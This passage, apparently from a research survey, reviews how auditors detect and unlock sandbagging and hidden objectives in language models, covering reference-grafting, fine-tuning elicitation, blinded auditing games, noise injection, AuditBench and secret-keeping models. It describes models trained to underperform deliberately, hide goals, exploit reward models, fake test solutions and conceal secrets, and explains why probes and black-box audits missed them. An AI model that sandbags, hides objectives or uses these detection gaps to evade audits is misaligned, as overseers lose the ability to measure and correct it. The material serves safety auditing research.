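Le and colleagues argue that steering failed on password-locked models because evaluators only added a fixed vector, and that a different edit of the activations works. They first find the direction v (a vector of length one) that separates a model's average activations when it answers honestly from those when it sandbags. Any activation h has a coordinate h·v along that direction. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces this coordinate with the honest average t* and leaves everything else alone:

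h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

In one small model, the coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the coordinate to 68 unlocked the model, but an evaluator who added 40 to the locked value would raise it only to 12 and see no change. Setting it to zero, another common edit, also falls short of the threshold.

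Across 11 password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. On password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model. The earlier result on steering therefore reflected the limits of one method, though evaluators could easily have mistaken it for a limit of access to activations.

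Grafting depends on information that a real evaluator would struggle to get. Le and colleagues computed the honest average from the model's activations when the prompt contained the password. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were enough, and they could come from a harmless subject such as school science even if the hidden ability was hazardous biology. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction taken from a model that sandbags on instruction recovered almost none of the hidden ability in a model trained to sandbag. Fine-tuning did as well as grafting did with the password, but it needs correct answers instead of a password.

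Neither grafting nor fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. Grafting left it slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. The model still had the ability, since the password restored it. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary steering largely fails on such models. However, fine-tuning and a prefill both did well on the circuit-broken Mistral base model in the table above, so the failure of fine-tuning on one circuit-broken model does not reliably predict its failure on another.

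### How fine-tuning can understate or overstate an ability

Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answers more probable, whatever their quality. If the demonstrations contain errors, the model learns them along with the task. If the demonstrations are in a style the model cannot imitate well, it may get worse at something it could already do. When Greenblatt and colleagues asked models to explain mistakes in code, even fine-tuning on good reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password, probably because the strong model behind the lock had been trained with reinforcement learning and had become better than the references.

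Evaluators can check whether an elicitation procedure damages a model by applying it to one that is already doing its best. If the score falls, the procedure probably understates other models' abilities too. Niyigaba and colleagues ran this check when they switched off attention heads, and accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

The opposite error is to teach the model something and then report it as a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to prompting, where asking a model to translate French as a professional would is a fair test, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies part of the ability being tested. After unlearning, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has exposed knowledge the model still had or taught it again.

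Half of the biology fine-tuning settings that Che and colleagues list used papers on hazardous biology, which could have taught the model some of the answers. The other half used harmless biology. The strongest evidence comes from a run with a single training step on 64 harmless texts of at most 512 tokens each, fewer than 33,000 tokens in all. WMDP-Bio scores still rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. So little unrelated text could hardly have taught the model that much about weapons, which means most of the knowledge must have been there already.

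The scoring method can also inflate the result. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. They first measured only which answer letter the model preferred, and grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and grafting recovered 35% of the hidden performance in coherent form. Someone trying to use the model for harm would need coherent text.

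Whether a safety evaluation should count taught abilities depends on who can retrain the model. If the weights are public, an ability that takes 64 examples to teach is a risk even if the model never had it before. For a closed model that customers can only prompt, counting that ability would overstate the danger.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning also does not help to estimate the gains from tools or scaffolds, or from very large training runs that teach new skills. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks when prompted plainly and 45% after fine-tuning. The original model might reach 60% if a customer connects it to a search engine and lets it check and revise its plans. The experiments on unlearned and locked models cannot rule this out, because they used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, gave them no tools, and relied mostly on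 multiple-choice questions.

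## Blinded auditing games with human teams

In the elicitation experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities and on which tasks, and they often had the password that revealed them. A real auditor has none of this information, and blinded auditing games come closer to that position. In these games, a red team trains one or more models with a concealed flaw, and a blue team has to find the flaw before a deadline without knowing what the red team did.

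Researchers who already know which model is flawed can show that a method gives different readings on flawed and sound models. Blinded auditors also have to choose which methods to run, decide how large a reading must be to count as suspicious, and reach a verdict when the methods disagree. Researchers who know the answer can easily choose the version of a method that produces it and explain away readings that don't fit.

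### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game with one model and four blue teams. Developers often train a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgements of quality. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five and new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. The errors had nothing in common except that exploiting them earned high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model's objective was to earn high scores from reward models. They also trained the model never to reveal this objective.

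The blue teams had varying levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data, and one team got no training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other bad behaviours that shared it. Three teams identified the reward-model errors and produced the list, but the team without training data failed.

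Some of the teams' methods were black-box. Auditors chatted with the model, catalogued its quirks and asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). When they prefilled its reply with the start of a private note, the rest of the note sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Teams broke through when they found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model to describe the errors in full. Access to the training data, which counts as outside-the-box access, therefore decided this game, rather than access to the model's replies or weights.

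Three teams succeeded and one failed, which is weak evidence that the data made a difference. If the data had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. How the winning teams found the answer is better evidence, but it may not apply to real audits. Anthropic warns that a real model's flaws may not trace back to a small set of documents that explains them all.

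### What interpretability added

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features it activated. Auditors interpret a feature by reading the training passages that activate it most strongly, and for one of these features the passages were about reward-model errors.

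Anthropic's researchers then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and does not use the audited model. With the same sentence as the query, it found the incriminating documents just as effectively as the white-box method, which had seemed to extract knowledge that the model was concealing. The fastest win in the game had used white-box access, but a search through the training data would have been enough.

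Sparse autoencoders did better on a harder problem, in which an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why the model added it. A semantic search for the recipe returns other recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors, and the researchers switched these on and off to establish that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Searching documents cannot provide this causal evidence. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they ran this test, and they say their work does not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

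The red team's training method may also have made the model unusually easy to question. Given an empty prompt, the model revealed information about the reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. One researcher expected a rate near zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training. This tendency may also have helped some black-box methods, such as having the model write both sides of a conversation, where the simulated user sometimes asked revealing questions.

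### The sandbagging game

Anthropic's game included no benign models, so auditors could assume that something was wrong without risking a false accusation. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on a game they helped run, Taylor and Bloom argue that judging whether a particular model is sandbagging is a different kind of problem, because an auditor must also avoid accusing models that are not sandbagging.

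*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes the auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025 with the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team submitted five models. Two were password-locked sandbaggers that scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some evaluation when given the password. The other three were benign and had to score within five points of the models they came from. The red team could also train harmless quirks into any model to confuse the auditors.

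The blue team estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging. To win, the team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

The blue team had the weights from the start. It could compare each model with a trusted reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not with the other four models. In phase one it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. In phase two it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. The team did not learn its results between the phases.

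| Model | What it was | Stated chance of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the reference | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the blue team classified only Oak correctly, and partly for the wrong reason. It gave its highest estimate of the chance of sandbagging, 92%, for a set of reasoning problems on which Oak was not sandbagging, and 75% for the hacking challenges, on which Oak was. In phase two the team was right about Cedar and Maple but reversed its correct verdict on Oak, so it classified two of the five models correctly, one fewer than it would have by labelling every model as not sandbagging.

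The stated probabilities improved more than the count of verdicts suggests. Their average squared error fell from 0.63 to 0.45, although answering 50% for every model would have given an error of 0.25. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the winning rule rewarded extreme answers. The rule also makes the verdicts sensitive to tiny changes, since Maple counts as correct by one percentage point.

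### Why transcripts and prompts failed

Black-box methods had worked fairly well in a 40-hour trial game. One sandbagger had learned from examples of deliberate mistakes, and its code contained errors that few programmers would make by accident, such as returning a table without its last row. The blue team gave this model a 91% chance of being a sandbagger, but gave only 49% to a second sandbagger, which imitated weaker models. It gave none of the three benign models more than 30%.

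For the final game, the red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Such a sandbagger's mistakes look natural because a weaker model really makes them. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 instead of 11, with much the same muddled reasoning as the model it imitated.

An auditor who updates by Bayes' law multiplies the odds of sandbagging, after each reply y to a prompt x, by

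P(y | x, sandbagger) / P(y | x, weaker model)

If the imitation is perfect, this ratio is 1 for every reply, and no number of transcripts changes the odds. An auditor would need a prompt that makes the two models behave differently, such as the password, which the blue team did not have. An imperfect imitation could also escape detection if the differences were too small for the team to notice, and the team found no suspicious behaviour in Cedar's transcripts.

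The benign models, by contrast, looked suspicious. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers to difficult science questions treated its 49.9% accuracy as possible evidence of calibration because it was so close to half. Yew was the trusted reference with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to be more capable, so they became suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed.

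Prompting for better performance misled the team further. It tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference. The benign models also differed in which prompts helped them, so the reference was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. The team correctly suspected Oak after an eight-point gain on the hacking challenges, but had no principled way to distinguish that gain from those of benign models.

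The rules also put black-box methods at a disadvantage, because the red team could train its models against the kinds of black-box monitoring it expected but not against white-box detectors. This reasonably models a developer who keeps white-box tests out of training, but one who trained against probes might defeat those too.

### Correct probes that the team did not trust

The blue team trained its probes on activations recorded while a model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character, then applied them to the models' work on the evaluations. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. The blue team therefore had a valid warning about Cedar during phase one, yet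 it reported that only Cedar should be deployed.

The team had good reasons for doubt. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The auditors saw this but had no clean way to remove the effect and check what remained. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, which made the team more suspicious of it, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

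Choosing a baseline is difficult because the auditor needs examples on which the model is certainly not sandbagging. Suppose that exam-style text raises a probe's score by 1 and sandbagging raises it by a further 2. Measured against casual conversation, an honest model taking an exam scores 1 and a sandbagger scores 3, so the auditor has to work out how much of each score comes from the exam format. Using other exam questions as the baseline removes that effect, but if the sandbagger sandbags on those too, both models score 0 and the auditor can't tell them apart.

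The blue team validated its probes by instructing each model to sandbag and checking whether the deception score rose as performance fell. Oak's score did not rise, so the team disregarded its probe. Later analysis showed this was the right decision, because Oak's probe gave no higher scores when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. The check could identify a broken probe, but passing it did not prove that a probe had learned to detect deception. Even in hindsight, it remained puzzling that the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played tic-tac-toe correctly than when it blundered.

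### Restoring an ability and detecting sandbagging

In phase two, the blue team trained a model many times on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a version of Claude Opus, and kept the trained model whose score had risen most. This raised Cedar above its password-unlocked performance on every task the team tried, and the team's estimate for Cedar rose from 25% to 96%. After the game, the researchers found that the same procedure also restored full performance in Oak, the other sandbagger, raising its score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points.

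An evaluator who wants to remove sandbagging only needs every model to perform at its best, and it does no harm if a benign model improves too, but detecting sandbagging requires knowing why a model improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the team continued to accuse it. The trusted reference also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems, which shows that a gain of that size was possible without sandbagging. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the demonstrated moves. When scores are noisy, keeping the best of several versions also tends to inflate the apparent gain, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

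The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much of a model's ability was hidden. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so most of the improvement from training went beyond the ability the red team had locked.

Part of the difficulty came from the design of the game. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password-locked model and a benign model that needs a better prompt both perform better under some other condition. They suggest the red team could have trained the benign models to their full ability first. That would have made improvement a clearer sign of sandbagging, but nobody can do this for a real model before auditing it.

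The team had no time to train any model on the hacking challenges, or to train Yew at all, so it trained Oak on other tasks and tested whether Oak's hacking improved. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and training it on one task usually helped on others. Oak's hacking did not improve, so the team lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. The new form of access led the team to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, because it had not checked whether the method could detect a model that sandbags on a single task.

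Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had restored hidden abilities in earlier studies, but here it gave no improvement on any model. According to the researchers' later analysis, the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew with more time, but Baobab would still have been a likely false alarm.

### Noise injection and other methods tried after the game

An earlier method had seemed to solve the detection problem. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever holds performance down before it destroys the ability itself, so the score rises for a while. They called this grey-box access because the tester does not need to know the values of the weights but does need permission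 to change them.

The researchers increased the noise in small steps and calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. Honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was 96% accurate on models not used to train it. Most of the sandbagging models were told to answer badly, but the method also worked on two password-locked models and on Mistral Large, which underperformed after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment.

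The effect nearly disappeared in the models from the auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.038 on other tasks. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread within either group, so the ratio is little help in judging a single model. Cedar also improved under noise when it already had its password. Improvements under noise may therefore reflect ordinary underperformance as well as sandbagging.

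The researchers also trained probes on transcripts of models instructed to sandbag. These probes detected Cedar on some tasks but missed Oak. Sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and hedging in both sandbaggers. But on the same evaluations, the most active feature in the original, honest Llama model was related to refusing an unethical request, which a blinded auditor might well have found suspicious. The researchers disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the blue team. They did all these analyses after the answers were known, so the results can suggest promising methods but cannot show that the team would have won with them.

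### How much the games can settle

On the whole, the results of both games support fuller access. Training data was decisive in the first. In the second, the probes indicated Cedar's sandbagging better than any black-box method, and fine-tuning finally exposed it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the promising methods need more access than outside evaluators often receive. But the blue team also had the weights when it recommended Cedar, even though anyone with the password could have unlocked the model's full ability through its input alone. Access to the activations did not help while the team could not tell whether its probes worked.

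The sandbagging game cannot measure how much each level of access helps. It had one blue team and ten models, counting the trial, and all four sandbaggers came from the same Llama model. The phases also differed in more than access. By phase two the team had already spent 160 hours on the same models and formed suspicions about them, some of which were wrong. Phase one mixed black-box methods with probes, so no team worked with black-box access alone. Taylor and Bloom say that using several blue teams would have been better than giving one team more access midway.

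The sandbaggers may also have been harder to detect than a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons. Cedar and Oak learned to imitate a weaker model and may not have had an internal representation of themselves as underperforming. Questions about deception, and probes for it, might work better on a model that has such a representation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises the same problem for model organisms generally. It examined seven families of openly released model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A real sandbagger might also have to reason in writing about when to underperform, and transcript readers could find that reasoning.

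### Sandbagging studies from 2026

Later studies have made more progress on removing sandbagging than on detecting it. Fine-tuning needs correct demonstrations, which nobody may be able to write for open-ended research. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested training under a supervisor weaker than the model. Reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to fool the supervisor, and imitating the supervisor's demonstrations was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. The method requires that the model be unable to tell training from deployment, according to the study's abstract as published by the research programme MATS. Otherwise, the model may perform well in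 training and sandbag again afterwards.

Some researchers have returned to black-box detection. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a test that psychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. On multiple-choice questions, a score far below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The test failed on small models instructed to sandbag, because they tended to favour certain answer positions. A model that always picks the first option scores at about chance when the options are in random order, just like one that knows nothing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats this preference itself as a warning sign, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated sandbagger could imitate a normal spread of answers. Cedar's training aimed to produce this kind of imitation.

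*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports much better results from combining two tests. The first checks whether a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for its overall ability. It detected at least 90% of runs in which the model sandbagged selectively, but only 35% of runs in which it underperformed evenly. The second compares the model's score on 40 questions with its past ability. Together, the tests detected 94–97% of sandbagging runs.

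These models were following instructions to sandbag. A model that imitates a real weaker model should produce a plausible pattern of answers. The second test needs an honest past score, which an evaluator seeing a model for the first time does not have. The first test wrongly flags 10% of honest models. If one model in 100 sandbags, the two tests together catch 95% of sandbaggers, and the second test adds no false alarms, then among 10,000 models the evaluator would flag 95 sandbaggers and 990 honest models.

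An evaluator may not know a model's true ability and so cannot tell whether a score is too low. *Propensities Please (2026)* instead tests whether a model underperforms when told that high scores will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. This can show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that any earlier score was false.

Larger games with human auditors are possible, but a bigger sample has not made the verdicts better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people carry out 104 audits of research projects, some of which a human expert had secretly sabotaged. The auditors had the code and a full record of the work, and they could run experiments, but they did not do significantly better than chance. Each audit lasted only 90 minutes, far less than the 240 hours the blue team spent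 on five models. A game also cannot be repeated with the same people and models because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, auditors who have learned the answer are no longer blinded.

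## Benchmarks of models with planted behaviours and secrets

An AI auditor can repeat the same audit hundreds of times because each run can start with a fresh copy that hasn't seen the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor to compare auditing tools on AuditBench, their collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. The auditor did best with tools that only send text to a model and read its replies. Most of this advantage came from scaffolds that wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. At least one later white-box tool has done better than these text-only tools.

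### AuditBench's models and its investigator

Every model in the benchmark is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. One kind of model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only reproduces the expected test results and presents it as a full solution.

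The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained document models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that the confession rate was about 51% for document models and 9% for transcript models. To lower these rates, the team drew out confessions with adversarial prompts and prefills, then rewrote them to give nothing away. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and lowered the rate to 1–2%. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training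 against confession give 56 models in total.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if a judge model found the planted one among them. This rule is generous, because an auditor who reports nine false suspicions along with the true one leaves much of the work to someone else. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall success rate for each set comes from 896 runs.

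### Success rates with and without scaffolds

| What the investigator had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a scaffold | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a scaffold | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a scaffold | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a scaffold | Black-box | 51.6% |
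| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues a passage without any chat format. When the investigator used these techniques or prefilling without a scaffold, it did no better than with chat alone. Scaffolds raised the scores for all three techniques by roughly 17 to 23 points. In each scaffold, another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, following the investigator's hint if there was one, and returned all of the target's replies. The level of access stayed the same, so the gain must come from the scaffold. Some of it may come from the larger number of replies, because tool outputs did not count towards the investigator's 25,000 tokens.

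None of the white-box tools had a comparable scaffold. Three of them read the target's activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which shows the tokens a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer) and an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words). These three always used the same 50 general prompts, and the investigator could not run them on a prompt of its own. The researchers did work on filtering the outputs, but comparing 58.0% with the white-box results still mixes a difference in access with a difference in how much help the investigator got.

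When neither side uses scaffolds, the black-box advantage disappears, and the value of white-box tools depends on the model. On document models with SFT, the five white-box tools (the three above and two kinds of steering) averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript models with SFT, the two figures were within a point. On KTO models, the white-box tools averaged 3.5 points below chat for document models and 3.8 for transcript models. Tools that read activations helped less on the KTO models, which had received the stronger training against confession, even though that training targeted only what the models wrote.

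The scaffolded tools' results also varied between groups of models. Text completion with a scaffold found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript models. Document models learned about the behaviour from running text, so asking them to continue running text may have reproduced something close to their training data. On transcript models with KTO, the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who expects a dangerous model to resemble that group has little reason to prefer any of these tools to chat alone.

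### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by running it on fixed inputs and having another model judge whether the outputs pointed to the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Text completion was a good tool, but investigators never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In document models, the scaffolded version reliably exposed behaviours that investigators found only about 15% of the time with the plain version. When they had prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

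Noisy tools also distracted investigators from better ideas. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed up the false leads. As a result, on document models with SFT, it scored 11 points lower than with chat alone. The black-box tool Petri caused a similar problem. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and half of them used those questions to pursue suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with some behaviours. Investigators with Petri identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

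Investigators sometimes guessed wrong even when they had good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions. Petri's summaries of another model quite directly described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

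Some tools did help the investigator detect opposition to AI regulation in the document model with SFT. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

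In the other case, the models that favour Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, but scaffolded user sampling exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript model. When these models wrote the user's message, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the models treated staff of different AI companies. Sampling the user's side of the conversation probably worked because the trigger was something a user would say about themselves. The autoencoder's readings came from 50 general prompts, which may never have activated anything related to the trigger.

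### Whether the benchmark favours one kind of tool

The training against confession used prompts and prefills, which made those two approaches harder. It did not cover user sampling, text completion or any white-box tool. If anything, this should have favoured the white-box tools, so the 51.6% for scaffolded prefilling is a strong result. The higher scores for text completion and user sampling are less robust, because a developer could also train a model to keep its secret in those formats.

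The choice of investigator probably matters more. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a modest model even when the benchmark came out, and neglecting a tool, chasing false leads and missing the right hypothesis were all its failings. A stronger investigator might write its own varied prompts, which would shrink the scaffolds' advantage, or make better use of noisy readings from inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolds may matter less as agents improve. They also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all trained with SFT, which may have made results on the KTO models look worse by comparison.

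Better steering has already changed one of the results. The benchmark's honesty vector came from a single pair of conversations, one honest and one deceptive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and either admitted it or deflected the question. They then made the same kind of edit as the reference-grafting that unlocked sandbagging models, but only to activations whose coordinate along the honesty direction fell below a threshold. They report that with this tool or a close variant, the investigator found the planted behaviour in about 80–90% of runs on document models, against roughly 40% with the benchmark's own honesty steering. That is about as good as scaffolded text completion on the same kind of model. The benchmark's poor score for honesty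 steering is therefore weak evidence of what access to activations can achieve. However, they report results only for document models, which were the easier half of the benchmark.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of added weights trained to make a model report what it learned in fine-tuning. With the benchmark's own investigator, the adapter beat every black-box and white-box tool that Sheshadri and colleagues had tested. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Its white-box method, which isolates the main direction in which the weights changed, did much better than earlier methods on document models but stayed near the baseline on transcript models. A second method, which amplifies differences between the two models' output probabilities, performed about as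 well. The paper calls this second method black-box, though it needs access usually classed as grey-box.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to serve one party's interests under a narrow condition. Five black-box techniques detected none of them, even when the auditor knew the condition. Results improved only when the auditor knew whom the model served, and even then some models without this training gave replies that looked loyal.

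### Secrets a model knows but will not state

AuditBench mostly concerns how models behave. Cywiński and colleagues studied whether an auditor can extract a specific fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They built three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never says it.
- One follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and never reveals what it says.
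- One answers every question as if it knew the user's gender, and denies knowing it.

The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. On one set of prompts, it asked for the secret directly, then guessed it from the reply and the output of one tool. The table gives its scores out of 100. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses, and random guessing would score 50 for gender. For the instruction, the score rates how close the best of five guesses came to the original.

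| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Best white-box tool | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Prefill | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User sampling | 7 | 97 | 98 |

User sampling performed best in all three settings, although no method worked well for the secret word. The best white-box tool differed by setting. For the secret word it was the logit lens, for the instruction it was a list of tokens whose vectors resembled the activations, and for gender it was the descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had to choose among these tools.

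White-box tools did worse than prefilling here because a model can refuse without recalling its secret. A request for the secret word is enough to trigger a refusal, so the word may never appear in the activations. A prefill makes the model continue as if it were about to answer, and answering requires the secret.

The same white-box tools did much better on ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint, where the model had to use what it knew. For the secret word, the best of them raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85%. For gender, feature descriptions raised it from 52% to 85%. The auditor got no such benefit when the same information came from an earlier version of the model that had not learned the secret. The prompt on which an auditor reads the activations can therefore matter as much as the choice of tool. Cywiński and colleagues compared only white-box tools on these prompts,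 so the results do not show how prefills would have done.

Prefills failed to extract the secret word, "gold", usually because the model named the wrong word, often "secret", rather than because it refused. Training had apparently suppressed the English token but left the concept intact. The same prefill succeeded far more often when the auditor asked for the word in another language. A team that asked for the word only in English would have concluded that the model was secure.

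Success also depended heavily on the choice of prefill. In preliminary tests on the gender model, ten similar prefills had success rates between 45% and 88%. The researchers could choose the best one because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not. This knowledge also helped them use the white-box tools, because they read activations at the words where they expected to find the secret, such as "I" and "my" in questions to the gender model. The small auditors also struggled with long lists of features, so a better auditor might narrow the gap between 87% and 98%.

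*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, a 2026 stress test, found that both black-box and white-box audits of secret-keeping models could be deceived.

### Traces of narrow training

In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported much stronger white-box results for the secret-word model. They had trained it only on conversations related to the secret, which biased its activations towards that word on every input. For the current version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, which removed the white-box tools' unrealistic advantage.

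Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain where such a bias comes from. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activations for each of the first five tokens. For token j, this average is

δⱼ = mean(hⱼ after − hⱼ before)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the average change often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. In one case, training on number sequences had given a model a preference for cats. When the researchers translated the change into tokens, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the change to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cats.

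Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent, which could also send five prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation results identified 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. For detailed answers, the rates were 30% and 1%. This is one of the clearest examples of white-box access improving an audit, and the advantage held when the researchers used a much earlier version of the model for comparison. However, an evaluator needs the weights of two versions, and a developer that shares the final model may not share an earlier one.

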